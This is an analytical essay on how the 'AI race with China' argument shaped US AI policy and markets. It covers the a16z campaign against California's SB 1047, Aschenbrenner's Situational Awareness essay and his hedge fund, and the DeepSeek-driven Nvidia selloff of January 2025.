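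The state Senate passed the bill by a wide margin in May. Andreessen Horowitz, which owned a stake in OpenAI, then launched stopsb1047.com, a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* (2024), the firm warned on the site that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies and also owned a stake in OpenAI, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called that claim "categorically false".

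Both also argued that the bill would benefit the largest AI companies. Andreessen had made a similar argument the year before, when Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that big companies "want a government-protected cartel". He drew on the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory in economics, named for two groups that wanted Prohibition, the Baptists out of sincere belief and the bootleggers for profit. Regulation can go wrong in this way, but the theory fits SB 1047 badly. Google opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and no Big Tech company had publicly supported it by that summer. However, Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed it in late August, and Anthropic gave it cautious approval.

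The firm argued its case better in its letter to Wiener, dated 2 August 2024, than on the website. The letter has only a few sentences on China, in which the firm wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to add burdens. The seven objections listed at the start are about costs, liability and vague drafting, and several had substance. Anyone who used enough computing power to adapt a covered model would have taken on the same duties as its original developer, however little the work cost. Auditors had no agreed standard for judging whether a model was safe. Startups would have had to pay outside lawyers for work that large companies do in-house, and their officers would have had to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury.

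Lawmakers responded to the detailed objections within weeks and changed much of this in mid-August. They removed the perjury penalty, replaced a planned regulatory agency with a board, and exempted adaptations that cost less than $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz was only one of several companies asking for changes, and Anthropic had proposed many of the amendments.

Andreessen Horowitz's warning about China is in tension with the rest of its letter. The firm predicted that the bill would drive developers out of California, and argued that they could escape its burdens by moving to another state. But a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American. The firm's examples of companies leaving or expanding elsewhere were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had gone to North Carolina and Texas. Wiener's position was that the law would follow developers wherever they moved. If he was right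 and the firm was wrong, the law would have bound most of the American industry, and the warning about China would have been stronger.

### What the veto message contains

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. The word "China" does not appear in his message to the state Senate, which mentions a race only when describing the effort to regulate "a technology still in its infancy".

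Newsom opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. This was a governor's concern for his state's economy, and he did not connect it to rivalry between nations. He also rejected two arguments that the bill's opponents often used. He wrote "I disagree" in response to those who said that California had no role in regulating threats to national security, and he added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

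Newsom's reasons are closer to the firm's other arguments. On Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, described its central principle as regulating harmful uses of AI and leaving research and development alone. Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is similar, as were the views of academic opponents such as Andrew Ng. But Newsom's point about small models conflicts with the firm's position, since it implies covering more developers.

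Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he did not give in his message. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, reported that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The claim about China may have come up in private. On the public evidence, it spread widely, and Fortune (2024) listed it among the opponents' main arguments, but it was never a stated reason for the decision.

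The veto delayed regulation in California by about a year. On the day he announced it, Newsom said he had recruited leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require developers to build in a shutdown switch or hire an auditor.

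### The ten-year moratorium and federal pre-emption

By 2025 Washington was more receptive to the firm. Anjney Midha, then one of its general partners, said that America "must win" and that AI companies should put growth ahead of worries about harmful uses, according to Semafor's *The US 'must win' the AI race with China* (2025). In a podcast that August, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) celebrated a change in policy from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", which they attributed partly to China's rapid progress.

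The most ambitious proposal was a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed as part of a budget bill on 22 May 2025. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements on the same theme. Its chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead", Transformer reported.

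Senators first made the moratorium a condition of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure, so that a state could keep its laws by refusing the money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it, saying that Congress should not block state protections for children and artists before passing federal ones. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had similarly objected that Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them. A senator could agree with this objection and still believe completely in the AI race.

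The industry's own figures made the length of the ban hard to defend. Andreessen Horowitz argued in its letter to Wiener that lawmakers could not sensibly fix thresholds in a bill, because the computing power used to train leading models was growing 4.1 times a year. If that rate somehow lasted for ten years, training runs would become about 1.3 million times larger. Change that fast is a good argument for rules that regulators can update, and an equally good one against a ten-year freeze.

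President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order in December 2025, he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money. He wrote that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win the AI race. This is the third of the four steps of influence, in which officials use a claim to justify a decision.

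It is much harder to establish whether the order would have been different without the firm's campaign. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so the firm's views were already represented in the White House. But David Sacks, who led the policy, was a venture capitalist with his own investments in AI, and Trump had promised deregulation before the moratorium failed.

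An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law when Congress passes a statute that does so or a court finds that the two conflict. The effect of Trump's December order therefore depends on lawsuits, pressure over funding, and whether Congress legislates. Developers must still obey SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a comparable New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in the same month as the order, unless a court or Congress overrides them.

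Court challenges to state AI laws may not succeed. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that SB 1047 was unconstitutional because it burdened trade between states far more than it helped Californians. The firm cited a 2023 Supreme Court case in which most of the justices preserved that test. But the pork producers who brought the case lost, and California kept its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs.

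### Leading the Future

In August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million before the November 2026 midterm elections. Transformer reported that it promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own.

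Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Bores treated the attacks as proof that the law mattered. The wording about China was important because it presented a state legislator's vote on safety plans and incident reports as a vote on national security.

Election results are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because political groups often support people who would have won anyway and candidates lose for many reasons. The larger effect may be on politicians who were never attacked. If a legislator quietly drops an AI bill after seeing the advertisements against Bores, the election results won't show it. The cost is also low for the donors. In early 2026, Andreessen Horowitz announced in *We raised $15B. Why?* that it had raised over $15 billion for new funds. The whole $100 million, which came from several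 donors, is less than 1% of that.

The announcement most clearly links the race narrative to the firm's business. The firm opens with the size of the new funds, then argues that it is "fundamentally important for humanity that America wins" and that America will probably lose its technological lead if the firm fails to push the country's policies in the right direction.

### What a venture firm must disclose

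American law requires much less disclosure in an essay than in an advertisement for a fund. Andreessen Horowitz registered as an investment adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2019, so its advertisements fall under the SEC's marketing rule. Under the rule, an advertisement is roughly a communication to more than one person that offers the firm's investment services. It must not present only successful investments or include important claims that the firm cannot support, and if it shows returns before fees, it must also show them after fees. Separate rules on private offerings stop most venture funds from advertising to the general public unless they sell only to wealthy buyers and check that those buyers qualify.

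An essay about China does not offer anyone an investment, so the marketing rule does not cover it. Andreessen had no duty to list the AI companies his firm had invested in or to explain that safety laws could cost them money. The general ban on defrauding investors still applied, but it has little bearing on an opinion about geopolitics.

Firms add notices to their essays to avoid crossing this line. Andreessen Horowitz states under its public writing that the content is not meant for investors and that the firm offers its funds only through formal documents. A longer version of the notice links to a list of the firm's investments. The $15 billion announcement also has such a notice, although its last paragraph thanks the investors in the firm's funds.

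These notices protect the firm more than they help a legislator, who would have to search the list to work out which companies a bill would affect. The letter to Wiener was more open, since it gave the number of the firm's AI holdings on the first page. But the firm offered the number as proof of its expertise and did not suggest that a reader might discount its advice. Rules on political money are stricter. Leading the Future must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, so voters can find out who paid for an advertisement that repeats the essay's argument.

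### Regulation sacrificed to rivalry

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the trade Andreessen proposed "the Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts that national security matters and asks whether dropping safety rules improves it. The answer depends on whether a lead in AI lasts, whether the rules slow companies much, and whether moving faster makes a country safer.

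Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that a temporary advantage is not worth giving up permanent safety. Andreessen Horowitz used the same trend to argue that a shrinking lead leaves no room for delay. Both readings are reasonable. If AI keeps spreading as it has so far, being a few months ahead gains little, and Abiri is right. The firm is right if a small lead becomes permanent past some threshold, but nobody has shown that such a threshold exists.

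Abiri's evidence that rules do little harm to innovation comes largely from environmental law. Abiri credits emissions standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, and cites a review that found the effects on competitiveness to be generally small. This supports the view that companies can afford well-designed rules. It is weaker evidence that such rules speed up innovation, and carmakers are not a close match for an AI startup with twenty employees.

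The article's strongest argument is about security. If companies release powerful models without testing them, hostile governments and terrorists can use them too. An American lead does not protect against a dangerous model that anyone can download from an American company. Abiri expects weak oversight to first help people carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation, then help them build biological weapons, and eventually leave countries with systems they cannot control.

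Still, the companies' complaints about cost and the patchwork of state laws have some merit. A small developer that sells across the country may have to follow different rules in different states on chatbots, hiring software and faked images. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and by that reasoning one good federal standard would be better than fifty state ones. The complaints are weaker against laws on the most powerful models. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every startup.

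How far a testing rule would set America back depends on details missing from the slogans. Suppose testing adds two weeks before each release. If engineers work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes two weeks late, but the delay never grows. If they can't start until testing ends, the delays add up, and the fourth release comes eight weeks late. Lawmakers can write a rule that produces the smaller delay, for example by letting companies test during training. They can't do much for a startup that never gets funded because investors fear the legal risk. That harm doesn't appear in any release schedule, and it is the one a venture capital firm is best placed to see and has the most reason to exaggerate.

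## Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" essay and his hedge fund (2024–2026)

Andreessen wanted America to win the AI race partly because he thought fearing AI was a mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on controlling systems smarter than people, does fear AI, but he also wants America to win because he thinks only a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. He made this case in a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), and went on to run a hedge fund of the same name. Hedge funds take money from wealthy investors and can borrow heavily or bet on falling prices. This one reached $45 billion in capital, according to Fortune (2026), before a fall in AI shares nearly destroyed it in July 2026.

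### From trend lines to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner started by measuring the growth of AI's inputs in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute behind leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (3.2 times) a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together they made training roughly ten times more effective each year, or 10,000 times over four years. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. In his view, another jump of that size by 2027 would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most mental work as well as people can.

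This is the best-supported part of the argument. The growth rates come from past measurements, and Andreessen Horowitz cited an even faster rate for computing power in its letter to Senator Wiener. The school ages are only an analogy, though, and the next 10,000-fold increase may not bring as much improvement as the last one.

Aschenbrenner then expects companies to put hundreds of millions of AGIs to work on AI research. They could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence. For that, research would have to go at least ten times faster, which is possible only if the steps that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, take less than about a tenth of the time research takes now. If they take a third, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only triple the pace. There was little data on this in 2024, so it was mostly conjecture.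 (Experiments run on chips, so the answer also affects how much chip controls matter.)

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what superintelligence could do for an army. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, at least as large as the gap in the Gulf War. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to defeat even nuclear weapons, for example by finding submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

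The Gulf War is evidence that a technological lead can decide a war, but the rate of progress Aschenbrenner expects is a guess. Iraq lost to weapons that the United States had already built in quantity and trained soldiers to use, whereas a laboratory's lead gives little military advantage until factories turn its designs into equipment. Aschenbrenner concedes that frictions could slow this down, but he expects robots to speed up the factories. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thinks nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

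### How a lead is supposed to buy safety

Aschenbrenner expected the West's better algorithms to give it the same advantage over China as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, which is a lead of one or two years by his own trend lines. But he warned that China could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than America, and steal the algorithms or the finished models from companies with poor security. So he wanted the government to lock down the laboratories and keep the largest data centres in the United States.

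Aschenbrenner argues that a lead matters for safety because it gives a country time to pause development. He thinks controlling superintelligence is a solvable but unsolved problem, and that developers may have to stop for, say, six months at a critical moment. A country two years ahead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", since a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage within months. He thinks that once America had clearly won, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

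This argument gives people who worry about AI a reason to race, which Andreessen's essay does not. But it is conjecture, and it works only if someone has the power to pause development. A two-year lead over China would not let OpenAI pause if Google were two weeks behind OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's answer is "The Project", a government AGI programme that he expected by 2027 or 2028. Without such a programme, or rules that bind every American developer, a lead over China gives little extra time.

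### How the forecasts had aged by December 2026

The forecasts about construction have held up well. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an online scorecard, cites an estimate that data centres' use of grid power grew 22% in 2025. It also lists ten gas plants that Meta ordered for one planned site in Louisiana. Aschenbrenner had argued that only natural gas could power the largest clusters, despite their builders' climate pledges.

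He also wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, which few people would now dispute for programming or mathematics. His prediction that automated research would begin also looks better founded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner has predicted economic growth of more than 10% a year, but the US economy was on track to grow about 3% in 2026, according to *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026). Unemployment was 4.1% in October, and workers who use AI said it saved them about 2% of their time. The forecast hasn't failed yet, because the essay put the explosive growth after superintelligence. Aschenbrenner has kept to his dates, and his investor letter of 24 November 2026 forecasts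 full superintelligence in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

Aschenbrenner's warning that China could catch up looks right, which weakens the rest of his argument. By the measure Abiri cites, American models were already only slightly ahead of Chinese ones. The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner thought would make it possible to slow down now looks much less likely. No government project has taken over the most advanced work, though he expected that to happen by 2028.

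### From essay to hedge fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says this was because he asked outside experts about a safety document, which the company saw as a leak. The essay came out in June. The New Atlantis dates the fund's launch to the same time, and Transformer to shortly afterwards. Both are partly right, since Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) was already introducing him as the founder of an AGI investment firm on 23 June. The firm gives September as its founding date, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), and Superinvestors' *Leopold Aschenbrenner* dates its first sales to investors to November.

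Aschenbrenner disclosed the business in an undated biography on the essay's site, where he wrote that he had "recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI". He named four main backers: Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman; and investor Daniel Gross. But the disclosure line on the essay's opening page mentions only his old job at OpenAI, so readers had to open another page to learn that he was starting a business based on his forecast. In a podcast he described the firm as a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank, according to a report that Caruso quotes.

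The fund first raised over $1 billion from 66 investors, who had to put in at least $5 million each. It returned 47% in the first half of 2025, compared with 6% for the S&P 500, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. By mid-2026 its reported return since late 2024 had passed 1,000%.

Borrowing magnified these gains. Fortune, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of its own. A fund with $1 of its own and $3 of loans holds $4 of shares, so it loses about two-thirds of its own money if their price falls 17%. In July 2026 traders lost patience with AI spending that showed no clear returns, some memory-chip shares fell 30%, and the banks asked for more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold most of the fund's public shares to the hedge fund Citadel at a 10% discount and told investors that he had lost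 about $30 billion.

Dina gives the July loss as 67%, which implies about $45 billion of capital beforehand. That is closer to Fortune's figure than to the "more than $20bn" in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). The fund lost 65% after fees over the whole third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, so it must have grown more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Anyone who joined at the end of June had lost about two-thirds of their money by September, though early investors were still far ahead.

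Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling (betting that prices will fall). He wrote in the November letter that he would accept volatility but "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". But Hedgeweek reported that he was discussing a return to borrowing and might raise new money in 2027.

### What the quarterly filings show and omit

Large investment managers in the United States must file a list of holdings, called Form 13F, within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The form covers US-listed shares and some options but leaves out short sales, loans and private companies. It shows holdings on one day only.

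The fund's latest filing, for 30 September 2026, lists a stake of more than $440 million in the AI cloud company SharonAI. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) lists four smaller stakes, in CleanSpark, IREN, Bitdeer and Fermi, worth about $91 million together. These five shareholdings come to about 5% of the more than $10 billion that the fund still managed. The fund also held options that gain value if shares in companies such as Nebius, Sandisk and Bloom Energy rise. The filing does not include the fund's largest known investment, an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, because Anthropic did not go public until November.

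SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and a further 11% in the first half of November. If the fund kept the whole stake, it lost about $275 million, but it may have sold on 1 October.

*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counts $13.68 billion of positions at the end of March, of which $8.46 billion were put options on AI chip companies. A put gains value when the share price falls. The 13F lists puts at the value of the shares they cover, so a put that cost $5 million but covers $100 million of shares appears as $100 million. The fund had therefore invested far less than $13.68 billion. The puts may have been a bet against chipmakers or insurance for other chip holdings, and the form does not show which.

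### When the forecast and the portfolio pay off together

The essay describes a scramble for every available power contract, and the fund invested in companies that had power or could supply it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the fund's largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It also held CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and Cipher Mining, a cryptocurrency company. Crypto miners already have sites with large electricity connections, which AI companies want. According to The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*, the fund was also betting against software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, on the theory that AI would replace their products.

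These positions gain value if Aschenbrenner's forecast comes true. They can also gain if enough executives and officials merely believe it, because companies then spend more on data centres. His policy advice is less favourable to the portfolio, because he wanted America to build power plants much faster, which would reduce the scarcity that makes existing ones valuable.

The sharper conflict is over slowing down. The essay's case for racing depends on being able to stop for six months, but a fund that has borrowed three dollars for each of its own loses all its own money if the shares it holds fall 25%. A pause in AI development could have ruined the fund in early 2026. Messinger, in *ChanaMessinger's Shortform*, had raised a similar concern that the backers seemed to care more about technological progress than about AI risk, so the fund would probably have an incentive not to slow down.

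A more charitable interpretation is that Aschenbrenner believed his forecast and backed it with money. His work on AI safety before he had a fund to promote supports this, and a manager who only wanted fees could have collected them with a much safer portfolio. Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025) reports that admirers saw him as a rare genius, while former colleagues saw a lucky novice turning hype into a sales pitch. His investors could also see within months whether he was right, which nobody can do with PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast.

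But the fund's results test only part of the essay. The fund's gains show that AI spending grew faster than the market expected, which competition between American companies could cause even if China did not exist and superintelligence brought no military advantage. The July loss is equally poor evidence against the essay, because the same portfolio without loans would have easily survived the fall.

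### Traces in Washington

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he had thought "some general or national security person" would read the essay and decide to act. A specialist in AI governance told the magazine that the essay's ideas were not new. That makes its influence hard to isolate. The chip controls that Aschenbrenner praises in the essay date from October 2022, before he published it. According to Transformer, Biden administration officials grew worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release, 18 months before the essay. Later in 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy, in which allied democracies would build AI quickly and deny rivals the chips, but he credited a draft from the think tank RAND.

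The closest match came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, the kinds of business the new fund was set up to buy. The recommendation resembles The Project, but it does not name the essay, and Altman had already used the Manhattan Project comparison with intelligence officials in 2017. The commission also left out the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that made racing defensible, which was that a large enough lead would make it possible to slow down.

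The essay completed the first of the four steps of influence. The recommendation is weak evidence for the second, because the commission endorsed a similar idea without citing Aschenbrenner for it. It does not reach the third, because the commission can only advise and Congress has not set up the programme. President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission invoked the Manhattan Project, but the mission uses AI for scientific research and leaves AGI development to the companies.

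On other points the Trump administration went against the essay. Its adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed predictions that AGI was close as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?", but American companies are building a data-centre complex there with the administration's support and a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

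### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes three dangers for a country that races. It may lose, since at most one side can win. It may start a war, because a government that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to strike first. Both sides may also skip precautions and lose control of the AI.

Aschenbrenner agrees with much of this. He expects strong incentives to attack the other side's computing clusters, and he writes that even a narrow American victory would probably be "pyrrhic". He and his critics disagree about whether America can avoid a close race by pulling far ahead. If it can't, then by his own reasoning a reckless sprint would follow, and the case for an agreement, even an unstable one, becomes stronger.

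Aschenbrenner argues that an arms-control agreement on AI would fail. The arms treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a little cheating changed nothing. With AI, he argues, a secret crash programme of a few months could decide everything. Yet he expects the largest cluster to need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of the electricity America generates, and nobody could hide that. A defender of his argument can answer that a country might be able to cheat with only stolen models and better algorithms in existing data centres. Inspectors would then have to check how countries use their data centres as well as count them.

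Other critics deny that China is racing. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely, because it treats AI as a matter of national defence when the threat is to humanity as a whole.

Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI, and did not claim that China was already racing. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared but had mounted a serious challenge a year and a half later. This answers the criticism that he misread China in 2024, but not the criticism that a loud American programme could prompt China to race. He expected soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar clusters to alert Beijing whatever Washington did. If he was right, quieter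 American language would only delay a Chinese effort, though the delay would leave more time to solve the safety problems he worries about.

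## DeepSeek and the market fall of January 2025

Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that China could catch up with American AI companies. Seven months later DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that few investors followed, released a model close to the best American ones. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Some commentators called the fall a national defeat, others a chance to buy cheap shares or a sign that the AI boom had gone too far. In Washington, advocates of fewer AI rules and advocates of tighter chip controls both cited DeepSeek, mostly to support policies they already favoured.

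### From the R1 release to the crash

DeepSeek's controlling shareholder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, according to the Reuters reporters Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*. In December 2024, DeepSeek published a language model called V3 and said it cost less than $6 million to train. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, it released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason through problems. R1 competed with OpenAI's o1 and was free for anyone to download. DeepSeek said using R1 through its own service cost 20 to 50 times less than using o1.

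Investors took a week to respond. AI shares rose sharply on Wednesday 22 January, after Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Over the weekend DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Sunday Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that beat America into space in 1957.

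The selling began in Asia on Monday, spread through Europe and reached New York, where Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Carew and colleagues put the loss in market value at $592.7 billion, and a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore put it at $589 billion. Both figures are more than double the previous record, the $279 billion Nvidia lost in September 2024. McKenna (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff* that the shares had regained over 6% by Tuesday afternoon.

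The delay is strange, because the cost figure had been public for a month and the model for a week. Over the weekend, though, far more people talked about DeepSeek, which fits Shiller's theory that stories move markets as they spread. But the app's popularity was also news, since it showed that American consumers would use a Chinese chatbot. There is no evidence that Andreessen's post moved prices.

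### Why a cheap model threatened chip makers

After two years of gains, Nvidia was trading at 56 times its annual earnings. That price made sense only if profits grew quickly. A buyer would have paid about 19 times earnings if profits tripled, but 28 times if they only doubled. Investors expected fast growth because they believed each better model would need many more of Nvidia's most expensive chips, but DeepSeek seemed to have matched American models with a small number of weaker chips.

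Companies that supply data centres therefore fell much further than companies that make AI models:

| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17% |
| Oracle | Data centres, Stargate partner | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Models and cloud computing | −4.2% |
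| Microsoft | Cloud computing, OpenAI's backer | −2.1% |

The main counter-argument that week was the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. A method that cuts the computing needed for each use of AI by 90% still raises demand for chips if use grows more than tenfold. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox on Monday, and analysts at Mizuho, Raymond James and Deutsche Bank made similar arguments. They showed that demand could rise, but nobody knew in January 2025 whether use would respond strongly enough to price for that to happen.

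### What the $5.6 million paid for

The research firm Bernstein explained the famous $5.6 million figure in a note reprinted in MacroBusiness' *Deepseek. Don't panic!* (2025). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, or 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure leaves out the cost of earlier research, failed experiments and data, and DeepSeek did not rent the chips.

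The published training cost is also for V3. Several reports that week, including Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, attributed it to R1, for which DeepSeek had published no cost. Reporters then compared the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend on whole data centres, which made the gap look far larger than it was.

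At a House hearing in April, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS believed the $5.6 million figure for the successful run, but put DeepSeek's full costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). He compared DeepSeek to a drug company, whose costs include the trials that failed as well as the one that worked.

The $5.6 million figure was misleading, but V3 was still efficient to train, so investors who dismissed the whole story because of the figure were also wrong. Bernstein's analysts calculated that V3 needed only about 9% of the computing used to train Meta's similarly sized Llama model, and they rated V3 as good or better on most tests.

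Some went further and accused DeepSeek of lying. Neal Khosla, a health-technology founder whose father's venture firm was an early backer of OpenAI, called the lab a Chinese "state psyop" that was faking its costs. According to *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025), Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, chips that American companies may not sell to China. Days earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", Transformer reported.

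Allen cited a later estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The total matches Wang's, but only a fifth of the chips were H100s. Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the export rules, and DeepSeek could have bought them legally.

### One price move, three interpretations

The patriotic interpretation came first. The Fortune article *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) said that China might be about to eclipse the United States. Kathleen Brooks, research director at the trading platform XTB, told Fortune (2025) that China was challenging American "tech dominance".

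A market note reprinted by Langer (2025) in *Finanshus* shows how doubts about chip sales could be taken as doubts about the United States. Nvidia and its four largest customers had added about 700 points to the S&P 500 over two years, and the index would have been 12% lower without them. The note called this the "American exceptionalism" premium.

Investors were mostly selling the companies that stood to earn money from the AI build-out, whatever country they came from, so the price changes don't support the idea of a national defeat. Alphabet and Microsoft, which competed directly with DeepSeek, fell much less than chip makers and power companies. Meta, another American model developer, was up at midday. SoftBank of Japan and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, fell 8.3% and 7%.

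Andreessen welcomed R1, calling it "a profound gift to the world" in another post. Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's firm, recalled in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that Sputnik had frightened the government into an expensive crash programme, which led to the moon landing and decades of American dominance. In this story, a shock is good news for anyone who builds technology. Peters (2025), a hedge fund's chief investment officer, accused Andreessen in *Andreesen* of "talking his book", or promoting his own investments, and added that nothing could be better for venture capital than an existential race. Andreessen's interests were mixed. His firm owned a stake in OpenAI, whose prices DeepSeek had undercut, but the smaller companies in its portfolio could build products on a free model.

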